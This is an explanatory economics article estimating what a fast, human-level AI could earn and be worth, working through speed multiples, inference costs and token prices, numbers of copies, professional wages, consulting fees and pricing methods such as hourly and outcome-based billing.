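# How much could a human-level AI that runs much faster than people earn, and what would it be worth?

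## What exactly is being valued?

A human-level AI is one that can do the cognitive work of a skilled professional about as well as that professional. Such an AI could also run faster than human thought. At ten or a hundred times human speed, it could in principle draft contracts, write software or analyze markets, and its owner could sell the results. Economists and AI researchers have worked out only parts of how much this would earn each year and what a buyer should pay today for all the future earnings, and there is no standard estimate.

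In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers might one day scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. The model could hold a job and think at many times normal speed, and anyone with spare hardware could copy it. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer. It makes sense to create another copy of her as long as the copy can earn enough to live on and pay off the loan for its hardware, so contract lawyers' pay falls until it nears the lowest wage that any one such lawyer will accept. Hanson also doubted that great speed would repay its cost at first, since co-workers and physical processes would still move at human pace. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of these emulations, or "ems", he put most wages at no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware, and argued that the speed of ems would by itself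 add little to economic growth.

Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, applied the question to language models. From trends in hardware, data and software, he forecast that a system in 2030 would work about five times as fast as a person, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. Its developer would own enough hardware to do 1.8 million years of human-speed work in 2.4 months. Steinhardt's conversion assumes 380 words of thought a minute without a break, so each of those years contains 8,760 hours of work, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A safer unit is the human-hour equivalent, which is the amount of work a skilled person can do in one hour, regardless of who or what does it.

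### Human-level at what, and at what cost?

Writers on AI define "human-level" or "general" intelligence in several ways, and the choice of definition changes the answer a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Those forecasts are now dated, but their age doesn't explain the 69-year gap between two such similar ideas.

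Some definitions of human-level AI are based on cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures ten abilities with tests adapted from human psychology. Speed is one of the ten and counts for a tenth of the score. The paper states that its definition is of human-level AI and is not a predictor of automation.

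The other family of definitions describes what a worker can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) records the standard objection to such definitions, that earning power tells us little about a mind. Cheap and plentiful software can take over someone's job without thinking anything like the person who held it. That is a real defect in a theory of intelligence, but it hardly matters for a valuation, because clients pay for the work.

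Overlooking cost is a more serious mistake, because the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general intelligence allows a system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A system at that limit would lose money on every hour of work sold at human rates. A valuation therefore has to account for human-level ability, speed and cost separately.

The system's ability may also be less even than "human-level" suggests. Steinhardt expected his 2030 system to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy, so he preferred to call it a "sped-up worker" rather than a "sped-up human". An owner can sell the system's time only for tasks it does well.

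### Faster, more numerous or cleverer

The speed multiple is the number of hours of human thinking that an AI does in one hour of clock time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a system that does what a human mind does, but much faster, a speed superintelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom calculates that an emulated brain with a million-fold speedup could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

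Bostrom distinguished this from two other ways of surpassing a person. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. So an AI can be faster, there can be more copies of it (separate instances of the same AI working at the same time), or it can be cleverer.

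Estimates often combine intelligence, speed and number of copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs in millions of copies and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Combining the three is fine for his purpose, which is to convey how large the change could be, but we can't use his description to estimate what a merely human-level AI would earn. Speed and copies change the number of hours worked, while greater intelligence changes the price of an hour. For example, a legal argument that no lawyer would have found can't be priced by the hours a lawyer would have spent finding it.

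Those two are, to a first approximation, the same thing. Write *N* for the number of copies, *s* for the speed multiple and *t* for the hours each copy runs. The supply of work, in human-hour equivalents, is

H = N × s × t

One AI running at ten times human speed does the equivalent of ten human hours of work in an hour, and so do ten copies running at human speed. A client who orders ten unrelated one-hour translations for next week cannot tell which arrangement produced them and has no reason to pay more for either. The owner has no reason to prefer one either, if running costs rise in proportion to speed. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson assumed roughly this for ems because an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power, which costs about twice as much. With language models, extra speed can carry a surcharge, in which case copies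 supply the same hours more cheaply.

The equivalence fails when the steps of a job have to be done in order. Suppose a job takes 100 hours of human thinking, and 40 of those hours are a chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. One AI at ten times human speed finishes in 10 hours. Ten copies at human speed can divide the other 60 hours but not the chain, so they need 40 + 60/10 = 46 hours, even if splitting up the work takes no time. A thousand copies would still need just over 40 hours.

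*Superintelligence 5* gives the everyday example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at the same time find it only a little sooner than one person would.

Splitting up work also makes it less efficient. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare imaginary AI companies whose researchers differ in speed, number and skill. They in effect assume that going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000, a fiftyfold increase, only about triples the useful labor. They deliberately chose a harsh penalty for adding researchers, and it applies to people working on one shared research problem. An AI that serves thousands of small clients with unrelated requests would lose much less efficiency, because its copies would rarely need to talk to each other.

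Speed is more valuable than extra copies when a task is a long chain of dependent steps or has a short deadline. A company that must answer a lawsuit by tomorrow morning will pay extra for a fast AI. Most professional work is due in days or weeks, and for that work, making an AI ten times faster is worth the same as adding nine copies.

Some writers' speed multiples also include more than speed. Greenblatt and Lifland give their AI researchers a multiple of 50, but that includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination, so the multiple per hour of clock time is at most about 17. Multiplying 50 by the 8,760 hours in a year would count nights and weekends twice.

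### Four different sums of money

"What the AI is worth" can mean at least four things. Suppose a client pays $1,000 for a job that uses $200 of computing, and would have paid up to $3,000. The owner's revenue is $1,000. The owner's profit is $800 before paying for sales staff, insurance and taxes. The client gains $2,000, which economists call consumer surplus when the client is a consumer. The effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use, depends on what the AI's work replaces. If a human consultant used to do the same job for $1,000 and now sits idle, GDP has not grown, even though the AI's owner has gained $800.

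In practice these sums differ widely. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together took in roughly $7 billion of US revenue from it.

A later working paper, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, puts the surplus at $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. It asked US adults how much money they would want for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The average answer in March 2026 was $124.50, but the median was $11.40. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* takes that gap as a sign that a few users get outsized value, and the totals depend heavily on those users. Even if the surplus were much smaller, users would still gain more than sellers.

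Sellers of new technology have usually kept little of the value it creates. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations in the postwar period. That is an average over very different products, and an owner with no close rival could keep far more. Still, the estimate rules out the common shortcut of treating the amount an AI would add to the economy as its income.

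Output and revenue can also diverge. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates total US AI production, including research and the training of new models as well as the running of existing ones, and adjusts it for quality using the prices developers charge for access. A company that uses a month of computing to train its next model has produced something without selling anything. If the price of a given quality of work halves and customers buy twice as much, output doubles while revenue stays the same.

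The sum at issue here is the owner's profit, year by year.

### From hours to a present value

Every estimate of that profit runs through the same chain, whether or not its author writes it down. It starts with the hours of work the AI can supply, multiplies them by a price per hour and by the share of the hours that finds a buyer, and subtracts the costs. For one year:

E = H × p × b − C

Here *H* is the supply in human-hour equivalents, *p* is the price per human-hour equivalent, *b* is the share sold, and *C* is the cost of computing and everything else.

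In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman gives the best-known version of the first two links. An AI equivalent to one human brain never sleeps, so it works 8,760 hours a year. At $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, it would earn $876,000 a year, which Shulman describes as close to a million dollars. At a speed multiple of 10, it would earn $8.76 million.

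Shulman presents this figure as the value of the labor at today's prices if every hour is employed. A forecast of income can go wrong at the remaining links. If the owner can sell only one hour in ten, the $8.76 million falls back to $876,000. The owner can switch off an idle AI to save electricity, but that doesn't recover the money already spent on hardware.

Because the first three links are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. Steinhardt's range for speed alone, from 0.5 to 20, is a fortyfold spread, and uncertainty about price widens the total further. The links also depend on each other. Today's price holds only for a price-taker, a seller too small for its own sales to move the market, and an owner who runs enough copies will move it.

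The last step turns a series of yearly profits into one number. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime and because next year's might never arrive. Present value corrects for both with a discount rate *r*:

PV = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Suppose an AI earns $100,000 a year after costs for three years and then becomes obsolete. At a discount rate of 10%, the three payments are worth $90,909, $82,645 and $75,131 today, or about $249,000 in total.

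If the same $100,000 came in every year forever, the sum would be E₁/r, or $1 million. If the profit instead shrank by a fixed fraction *d* each year, the sum would be E₁/(r + d). Profits could plausibly fall 40% a year in a market where better and cheaper models keep arriving, and the AI would then be worth $200,000.

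## How fast can such an AI run, and what does speed cost?

The speed multiple and the cost of computing both depend on how a language model produces text. A model reads and writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word each. To choose the next token, it runs a calculation called a forward pass over all the text so far, including the token it has just produced, so it can't start the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth. A data center can run thousands of conversations at once, but the model still writes each one token by token.

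The clock rate of a chip is a poor guide to that pace because, as an older post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, explains, a single tick accomplishes very little. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, but that does not make an AI millions of times faster than a person. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, which is over 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has to do about 200 of these larger multiplications in a row for every token, which takes 20 milliseconds, so it writes 50 tokens a second. That figure is a much better starting point than the clock rate, though engineers have since found ways to exceed it.

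### Memory and network delay

In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) analyzes what limits a language model's speed and how much it costs to run one faster. For a given model and type of chip, Erdil searches over the number of chips, the ways of dividing the work among them, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). This produces a curve of the lowest cost per token at each serial speed, which is the number of tokens per second a single user receives.

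In the simplest case, one chip runs the whole model on short texts:

time per token = max(W / M, 2nk / F)

Here *W* is the size of the model in bytes, *M* is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, *n* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), *k* is the batch size, and *F* is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. For each forward pass, the chip has to read every parameter from memory once and do about two operations per parameter for each request in the batch. It does both at the same time, so the pass takes as long as the slower of the two.

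This example applies Erdil's hardware figures to Llama 3 8B, a small open model whose 8 billion parameters fill 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds, which allows about 200 tokens a second. For one user, the arithmetic in each pass takes only 16 millionths of a second, and the processor spends the rest of the time waiting for memory. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and serves a single user, a million tokens cost about $2.70. The operator can add some 300 users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. None of them would notice a slowdown, and the cost would fall to about a cent per million tokens.

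Splitting a model across several chips reduces the reading time, because each chip reads only its own part. But the chips then have to combine their partial results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes several microseconds. For Llama 3 70B, which is about nine times larger, Erdil's simplified formula gives a top speed of 234 tokens a second, reached with 26 chips. Each token then takes 1.6 milliseconds of reading and 2.6 milliseconds of waiting for the network. With 100 chips, the reading time would drop to 0.4 milliseconds, but the waiting time would rise to 5.8 and speed would fall to about 160 tokens a second.

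A given model on a given type of chip has a top speed that no amount of money can raise. Larger models have lower top speeds. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. If greater ability requires a larger model, a more capable AI will have a lower top speed on the same type of chip.

When texts are short, network delay limits speed more than memory does, so doubling the memory bandwidth, *M*, would cut the time per token by only about 20% or less. With long texts, memory becomes the tighter limit. A model stores data on all the earlier text and usually has to read it again for each new token. Each user's data is separate, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount read per user. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, working on a text of 100,000 tokens, reads 36 gigabytes of stored data per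 token, which alone costs about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has a more compact design that stores a sixth as much. Professional work often involves long files, so an AI that sells such work will often run into the memory limit.

### Why fast service costs more

In the simplified formula, running at top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible service. In Erdil's full model, the cost rises much more steeply with speed, because the model accounts for the network's limited capacity. The chips exchange more data when they handle more requests, so an operator who wants speed has to shrink the batch, which leaves fewer users to share the rent on the chips.

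Erdil's results for DeepSeek-V3 show how steeply cost can rise with speed. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, 54 of them can serve 247 requests together at 116 tokens a second per request, for $1.10 per million tokens. The top speed is 215 tokens a second, which 14 chips reach by serving one request at a time, for about $36 per million tokens. This increase in speed, slightly less than a doubling, multiplies the cost per token by 33, so a sensible operator would stop well short of the top speed.

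Speculative decoding partly gets around the one-at-a-time rule. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Checking is faster than writing because the large model can process all the drafted tokens in parallel. The method doesn't change the statistical distribution of the output. Erdil finds that if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, the time per token can fall by about half at the same cost.

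Newer hardware has also made speed cheaper. In benchmarks from *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), Nvidia's GB300 system had 20 times the throughput of H100 chips when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times the throughput at 120 tokens a second. Going from 40 to 120 therefore reduced throughput by a factor only a fifth as large on the newer system. Erdil's dollar figures are for H100s and are out of date, but the reasons for the trade-off still hold.

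### From tokens to human thought

To convert tokens per second into a speed multiple, we need a rate for human thought. The research group Epoch AI assumes 380 words a minute, because people think far more than they say or write. At that rate, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would then think six times as fast as a person.

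However, counting words of thought is a weak measure. An experienced lawyer may spot the flaw in a contract without putting the reasoning into words, while a model may write out every step and several false starts. On other tasks the model uses fewer words than expected. Epoch gives the example of translation, which takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

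Alternatively, Epoch counts the tokens a model needs to finish a job, using software tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and records how long people take on each task. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour human working day would correspond to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times as many as in the word-based conversion.

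The two conversions give very different speed multiples:

| Tokens per second | Speed multiple, by words of thought | Speed multiple, by tokens per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| 750 | 90 | 2.7 to 27 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 3.6 to 36 |

The multiples in the right-hand column are for a model that writes all the tokens in sequence. They are higher if the model reads some of the tokens instead of writing them, or if several copies divide the task. The column covers only software tasks and a model from 2025. Even so, a model that writes 50 tokens a second could be slower than the person it replaces if it needs a million tokens for an hour's work. Using fewer tokens for a job raises the speed multiple, just as a faster chip does.

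Steinhardt's forecast of five times human speed by 2030 uses the same human speed of 380 words a minute, so it amounts to about 42 tokens a second. Xie and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, at around 40. By Steinhardt's measure, the forecast speed was reached about four years early.

The cost of a day's work also depends on how many tokens it takes. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $40 per million output tokens in late 2026, according to the companies' price lists, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. At that price, the 240,000 tokens in a day of human thought cost $9.60, compared with $4.80 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.40 for GPT-6.2 Sol. If a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, it costs $32 to $320 at $40 per million.

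Reading adds to the cost. Fable 5.2 charges $8 per million tokens of new input, but only 20 cents per million for text the system has recently processed and stored. Suppose an AI works on a 100,000-token case file in 200 steps and rereads the whole file at each step. It reads 20 million tokens, which would cost $160 at the full price and about $4 at the reduced one. An owner who doesn't set up the work to get the reduced price could spend more on reading than on thinking.

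### What buyers pay for speed

In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that it ran at 2.5 times the standard speed for six times the price, or $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens. Xie and colleagues found that fast mode at first delivered more than 100 tokens a second, but had slowed to about 70 by May, only 1.75 times the standard speed. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, spent 80% of its AI budget on fast mode in April.

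The surcharge has since fallen. For Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges twice the standard rate for up to 2.5 times the speed. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the model and its abilities are the same, and it produces more tokens per second but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token. OpenAI also charges double for its fast mode. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, it guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens a second on GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly ten times human speed by the word-based conversion.

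OpenAI's price list covers both faster and slower service, so it is possible to price the same day of human thought at several speeds. These are the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Service | Multiple of standard price | Price per million output tokens | Price of 240,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, within 8 hours | 0.6 | $24 | $5.76 |
| Background, within 2 hours | 0.7 | $28 | $6.72 |
| Standard | 1 | $40 | $9.60 |
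| Fast | 2 | $80 | $19.20 |
| Ultrafast, through February 2027 | 3 | $120 | $28.80 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 6 | $240 | $57.60 |

A human-hour equivalent of work is therefore cheapest when the AI runs slowly. An owner who needs a hundred days' worth of separate small jobs done by tomorrow can run a hundred copies at standard speed for $960. The same work costs $1,920 in fast mode.

Whether the surcharge matters again depends on how we convert tokens to hours of work. If we convert by words of thought, an hour of work at the highest Ultrafast rate costs $7.20, which is small next to the $100 an hour in Shulman's example. If we convert by tokens per finished task, it costs $24 to $240, and an owner earning $100 an hour would lose money at the upper end of that range.

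The cost to a company that owns its model and chips may be much lower than these prices. Xie and colleagues believed that fast mode for Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most profitable product, which suggests that much of the sixfold price was margin. Erdil's model also gives reason to doubt that prices follow costs closely. To match the speeds that commercial providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to buyers rises with roughly the cube of its speed. On that part of the cost curve, 1% more speed costs about 3% more, and 2.5 times the speed would cost about 16 times as much if the same slope continued. Anthropic and OpenAI now charge double. Their standard service probably runs with large batches on the flatter part of the curve, where extra speed costs little.

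### The fastest hardware

Ultrafast service uses a different kind of chip, made by Cerebras. Each chip is an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips, and holds 44 gigabytes of very fast memory. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on this hardware, as much as 14 times the standard speed. That is 90 times human speed, measured in words of thought. If newer models gain as much, a buyer from March 2027 will pay six times the price for up to 14 times the speed, a better rate than Anthropic's first fast mode.

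Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) attributes the speedup to memory bandwidth, since the model's parameters never leave the wafers. Erdil's analysis suggests this is only part of the reason. Chips from Groq, another maker of fast hardware, had about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, yet ran models only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based services. A wafer also avoids much of the delay in moving data between chips, because more of the data can stay on one piece of silicon.

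The drawback is that a wafer has less memory for large models, long texts and many simultaneous users. A current high-end GPU holds 288 gigabytes, over six times as much. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system and its supporting server cost $450,000. OpenAI first offered Ultrafast to a small group of customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew.

Smaller models run faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a reduced version of a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. The startup Taalas built the parameters of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the chip itself. Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the company also compressed the parameters aggressively. Measured in words of thought, 17,000 tokens a second is about 2,000 times human speed,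 but this small model from 2024 is far below human level. A human-level model on such a chip would be extremely fast, though its owner would need new chips for every new version.

### How many workers could one company run?

The supply of AI work depends on the number of copies as well as the speed of each. Epoch AI also estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could have run in about September 2025, on the tasks its models could already do. It began with the number of tokens GPT-5 could generate in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

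Epoch also estimated the number of tokens from actual use. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for software that connects to the model directly, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined this with its other calculation to get a median of 19 trillion.

At 240,000 tokens per working day, 19 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to about 80 million workers. A day of finished software work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch's overall median is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that spread comes from not knowing how many tokens equal an hour of human work.

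An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch estimates at 10¹⁵ operations a second. This gives about 100,000 workers, 70 times fewer than Epoch's median. The older method would be better than counting tokens if a human-level AI had to do as much arithmetic as a brain. Current models do far less per token, so counting tokens suits them better. However, a future human-level model might be larger than GPT-5, and the same chips would then run fewer workers.

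Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 is 1.8 million years of human-speed work in 2.4 months, which would require about 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed. They would do 216 million human hours of work a day, or 27 million eight-hour working days. Epoch's matching figure for OpenAI, also based on words of thought, is 80 million, so OpenAI had apparently passed the forecast by 2025. But GPT-5 couldn't do most of what 80 million employees do, so OpenAI could produce the tokens well before it could sell them as professional work.

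A company can use the same supply of tokens to run fewer copies at a higher speed. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, enough for 4.4 million copies at 50 tokens a second or 2.2 million at 100. In practice the number at 100 would be lower, because the smaller batches that make each copy faster also reduce the chips' total output.

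## What would it earn at today's wages and consulting fees?

A price-taker can sell any number of hours at the going rate, so its earnings are that rate times the hours it sells. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives a figure of $876,000 a year for round-the-clock work at $100 an hour. An AI working at a hundred times human speed would earn $87.6 million a year at the same rate.

The rate matters as much as the speed. Many managers, software engineers, lawyers and doctors earn more than Shulman's $100 an hour, and some financiers, senior executives and new researchers at OpenAI earn over $1,000. As an illustration, one AI that sold every hour would take in these amounts each year:

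| Price per human-hour equivalent | Human speed | 10 times human speed | 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $438,000 | $4.38 million | $43.8 million |
| $100 | $876,000 | $8.76 million | $87.6 million |
| $450 | $3.94 million | $39.4 million | $394 million |
| $1,000 | $8.76 million | $87.6 million | $876 million |

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts a software engineer's time at $50 to $100 an hour. An expert witness in a US lawsuit typically charges $450 an hour. The bottom row is hard to defend for an AI that is only as good as a skilled professional, because people who earn $1,000 an hour are usually well above that level or hold positions of trust that few companies would give to a new AI.

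Assuming that every hour can be sold is a bigger leap than assuming any of these rates. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so more than three quarters of Shulman's $876,000 comes from nights, weekends and holidays. An AI running at 100 times human speed would need the equivalent of 438 full-time jobs to stay busy all year. If its owner finds only one, the AI does the year's work in 20 hours and earns $200,000, the same as an AI at human speed would earn from that job.

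At the leading models' standard token prices, the computing for an hour's worth of software work costs $4 to $40. An owner who charges $100 an hour would keep $60 to $96 before other expenses. Over 87,600 hours of work a year, that comes to $5.3 million to $8.4 million. Because these estimates use standard token prices, they fit ten copies working at human speed better than one AI working ten times as fast.

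But the low cost of computing also casts doubt on the $100. A client who can buy an hour's worth of AI work for $4 to $40 has no reason to pay $100 for it unless the models already on sale can't do the job, and for now they often can't. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee when its staff tested them on real Epoch tasks in November 2026. The first human-level AI would therefore compete mainly with people, and human pay would be a fair guide to its price until a comparable AI went on sale.

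### What consultants charge

Consultants charge several times Shulman's rate. FTI Consulting (2026), a firm that advises companies on restructuring, investigations and lawsuits, publishes its average hourly rates and the share of working time that its staff bill to clients. Dividing revenue by the hourly rate gives a rough number of hours sold. It is only rough because some revenue comes from success fees and from expenses that clients reimburse. The 2025 figures for the three divisions that bill mainly by the hour are:

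| Division | Average hourly rate | Share of time billed | Consultants | Revenue | Approximate hours sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | $529 | 60% | 2,297 | $1,551 million | 2.9 million |
| Forensic and litigation | $442 | 57% | 1,541 | $765 million | 1.7 million |
| Economic consulting | $583 | 59% | 1,014 | $721 million | 1.2 million |

Each consultant sells about 1,200 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 14%. An AI at human speed that sold every hour at the economic consulting rate would bring in $5.1 million a year, and one at a hundred times human speed would bring in $511 million, about 70% of the division's revenue. To earn that much, a single AI would have to take over most of the work of a thousand-person business without lowering the price.

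Revenue per consultant provides a second estimate. Charles River Associates, an economics consultancy, had revenue of $752 million and 959 consultants, or about $784,000 per consultant, according to its *2025 Report*. The figure was about $727,000 in fiscal 2024, up from about $621,000 the year before, according to Birjandi and Zadeh in the University of Chicago's ProMarket.

The $784,000 figure covers only the hours a human consultant bills. Charles River Associates reports that its consultants bill 77% of their time. If a working year is 2,080 hours, they bill about 1,600 hours a year at roughly $490 an hour. An AI that billed around the clock at that rate would earn $4.3 million a year at human speed and $43 million at ten times human speed. If it worked at ten times human speed but billed only a consultant's usual hours, it would earn $7.8 million.

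Consulting firms keep little of their fees as profit. At FTI Consulting, direct costs such as consultants' pay took 68% of 2025 revenue, and selling and administration took another 21%. Operating profit was about 10%. An AI's owner would replace most of the pay with much cheaper computing, but would still have to find clients, write contracts and collect payment. If clients paid the same fees, the owner's margin could be several times that of an ordinary consultancy.

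### What clients buy besides hours

Clients might well refuse to pay the same fees, because a consultant's rate covers more than the consultant's time. The clearest example is litigation, where US judges can exclude an expert whose methods are unsound under the Daubert standard. Birjandi and Zadeh argue that clients in large cases hire the expert with the best record of passing that test and the most credible method for the dispute, and pay little attention to price. In some specialties only a few people qualify. Expert fees in one monopolization case can run well over $25 million, and a client with that much at stake has little to gain from hiring a cheaper expert.

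Clients also pay for reputation and contacts. Charles River Associates attributes its success partly to repeat business, name recognition and highly educated staff (79% of its senior consultants have advanced degrees). It also works with outside professors, who testify for its clients and bring in new ones. Its chief executive told shareholders that the firm's value lies in expert judgment, not in machines determining an answer. The firm has an interest in saying so, but Birjandi and Zadeh, who expect AI to shrink the industry's workforce, also say that courts will keep requiring credentialed people to testify.

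They estimate that AI could automate 50 to 60% of the work in antitrust cases and 60 to 70% in employment discrimination cases. This covers data collection, modeling and drafting, but not the testifying expert's own contribution. If these estimates are about right, a human-level AI could do most of the work and still be unable to sell the service by itself.

Someone also has to take responsibility for bad advice. A court can question a witness under oath, and a client can sue a consulting firm, so an AI's owner would have to accept that liability or pay someone else to. Lawyers may also hesitate to give an outside provider the confidential case files its AI would need, because sharing them could weaken the legal privilege that keeps them secret.

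Reputation might eventually favor the AI. In his essay on uploads, Hanson suggested that a large number of standardized workers could have a special advantage in building a reputation in trades such as contract law. If every copy works the same way, a client who has tried one knows what to expect from the others. But a public failure would also do more damage, since it would give clients reason to distrust every copy.

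A new AI could avoid much of this problem by doing the analysis as a subcontractor to a consultancy, which would deal with the client and supply the witness. The consultancy would have no reason to pay more than it saved in staff costs. For illustration, 68% of FTI Consulting's hourly rates is about $300 to $400. That includes the pay of senior people whom the AI would not replace, so a realistic price for analysts' work would be lower, though perhaps still above Shulman's $100.

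### How pricing changes what speed is worth

Hourly billing pays a fast worker less for each job. An event study, which measures how far a piece of news moved a company's share price, used to take a junior analyst two to four days, according to Birjandi and Zadeh. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can now produce one in under an hour, not counting human review. If the analyst took three eight-hour days and the firm charged $300 an hour, the study would cost the client $7,200. An AI that finished in an hour would earn $300 at the same rate.

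With a fixed fee, the AI would earn the full $7,200 and could start the next job an hour later. Billing openly for the hours a human would need amounts to a fixed fee, because the owner and client have to agree on that number in advance. The number of lawsuits that need event studies would then limit the owner's income. At one study an hour, the AI would earn $63 million a year, but it would need 8,760 orders.

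Clients can't easily see how long a job took, so a firm can still charge ten hours for work that now takes two, as Birjandi and Zadeh point out. Law firms' experience suggests that sellers can keep the gains for some time. Their revenue rose 13% in 2024 and their net income 17%, even as AI shortened many tasks. In a 2025 survey by BigHand, every law firm said AI had affected its pricing strategy, but only a third had changed their pricing model. Clients can also buy AI tools and do the work themselves, as many corporate legal departments have started to do.

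Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, offer a theory of which pricing method suits which job. It depends on how well the client can measure the results, and how well the client can see what the work cost the consultant. When payment depends on both results and inputs such as hours, the best contract weights them as follows:

weight on results / weight on inputs = noise in the cost measure / noise in the results measure

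"Noise" is the variance of each measure, or how loosely it tracks the consultant's effort. If results are four times as noisy as recorded hours, they should get a quarter of the weight that hours get. AI makes hours a noisier measure, because two consultants can deliver identical reports after very different amounts of human work. Under the theory, there should therefore be less hourly billing. Where neither hours nor results are informative, a flat retainer is best under the theory, which pays the consultant for being available.

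A fast AI could earn the most under outcome-based pricing. Suppose an AI checks a company's past invoices for overpayments, and its owner keeps 20% of whatever the company recovers. If the company gets back $200,000, the owner earns $40,000, whether the search took an hour or a month. A faster AI can search more companies' records in the same time, but suppliers won't issue refunds any sooner, so the owner still waits for the money. The owner also bears the cost of searches that find nothing.

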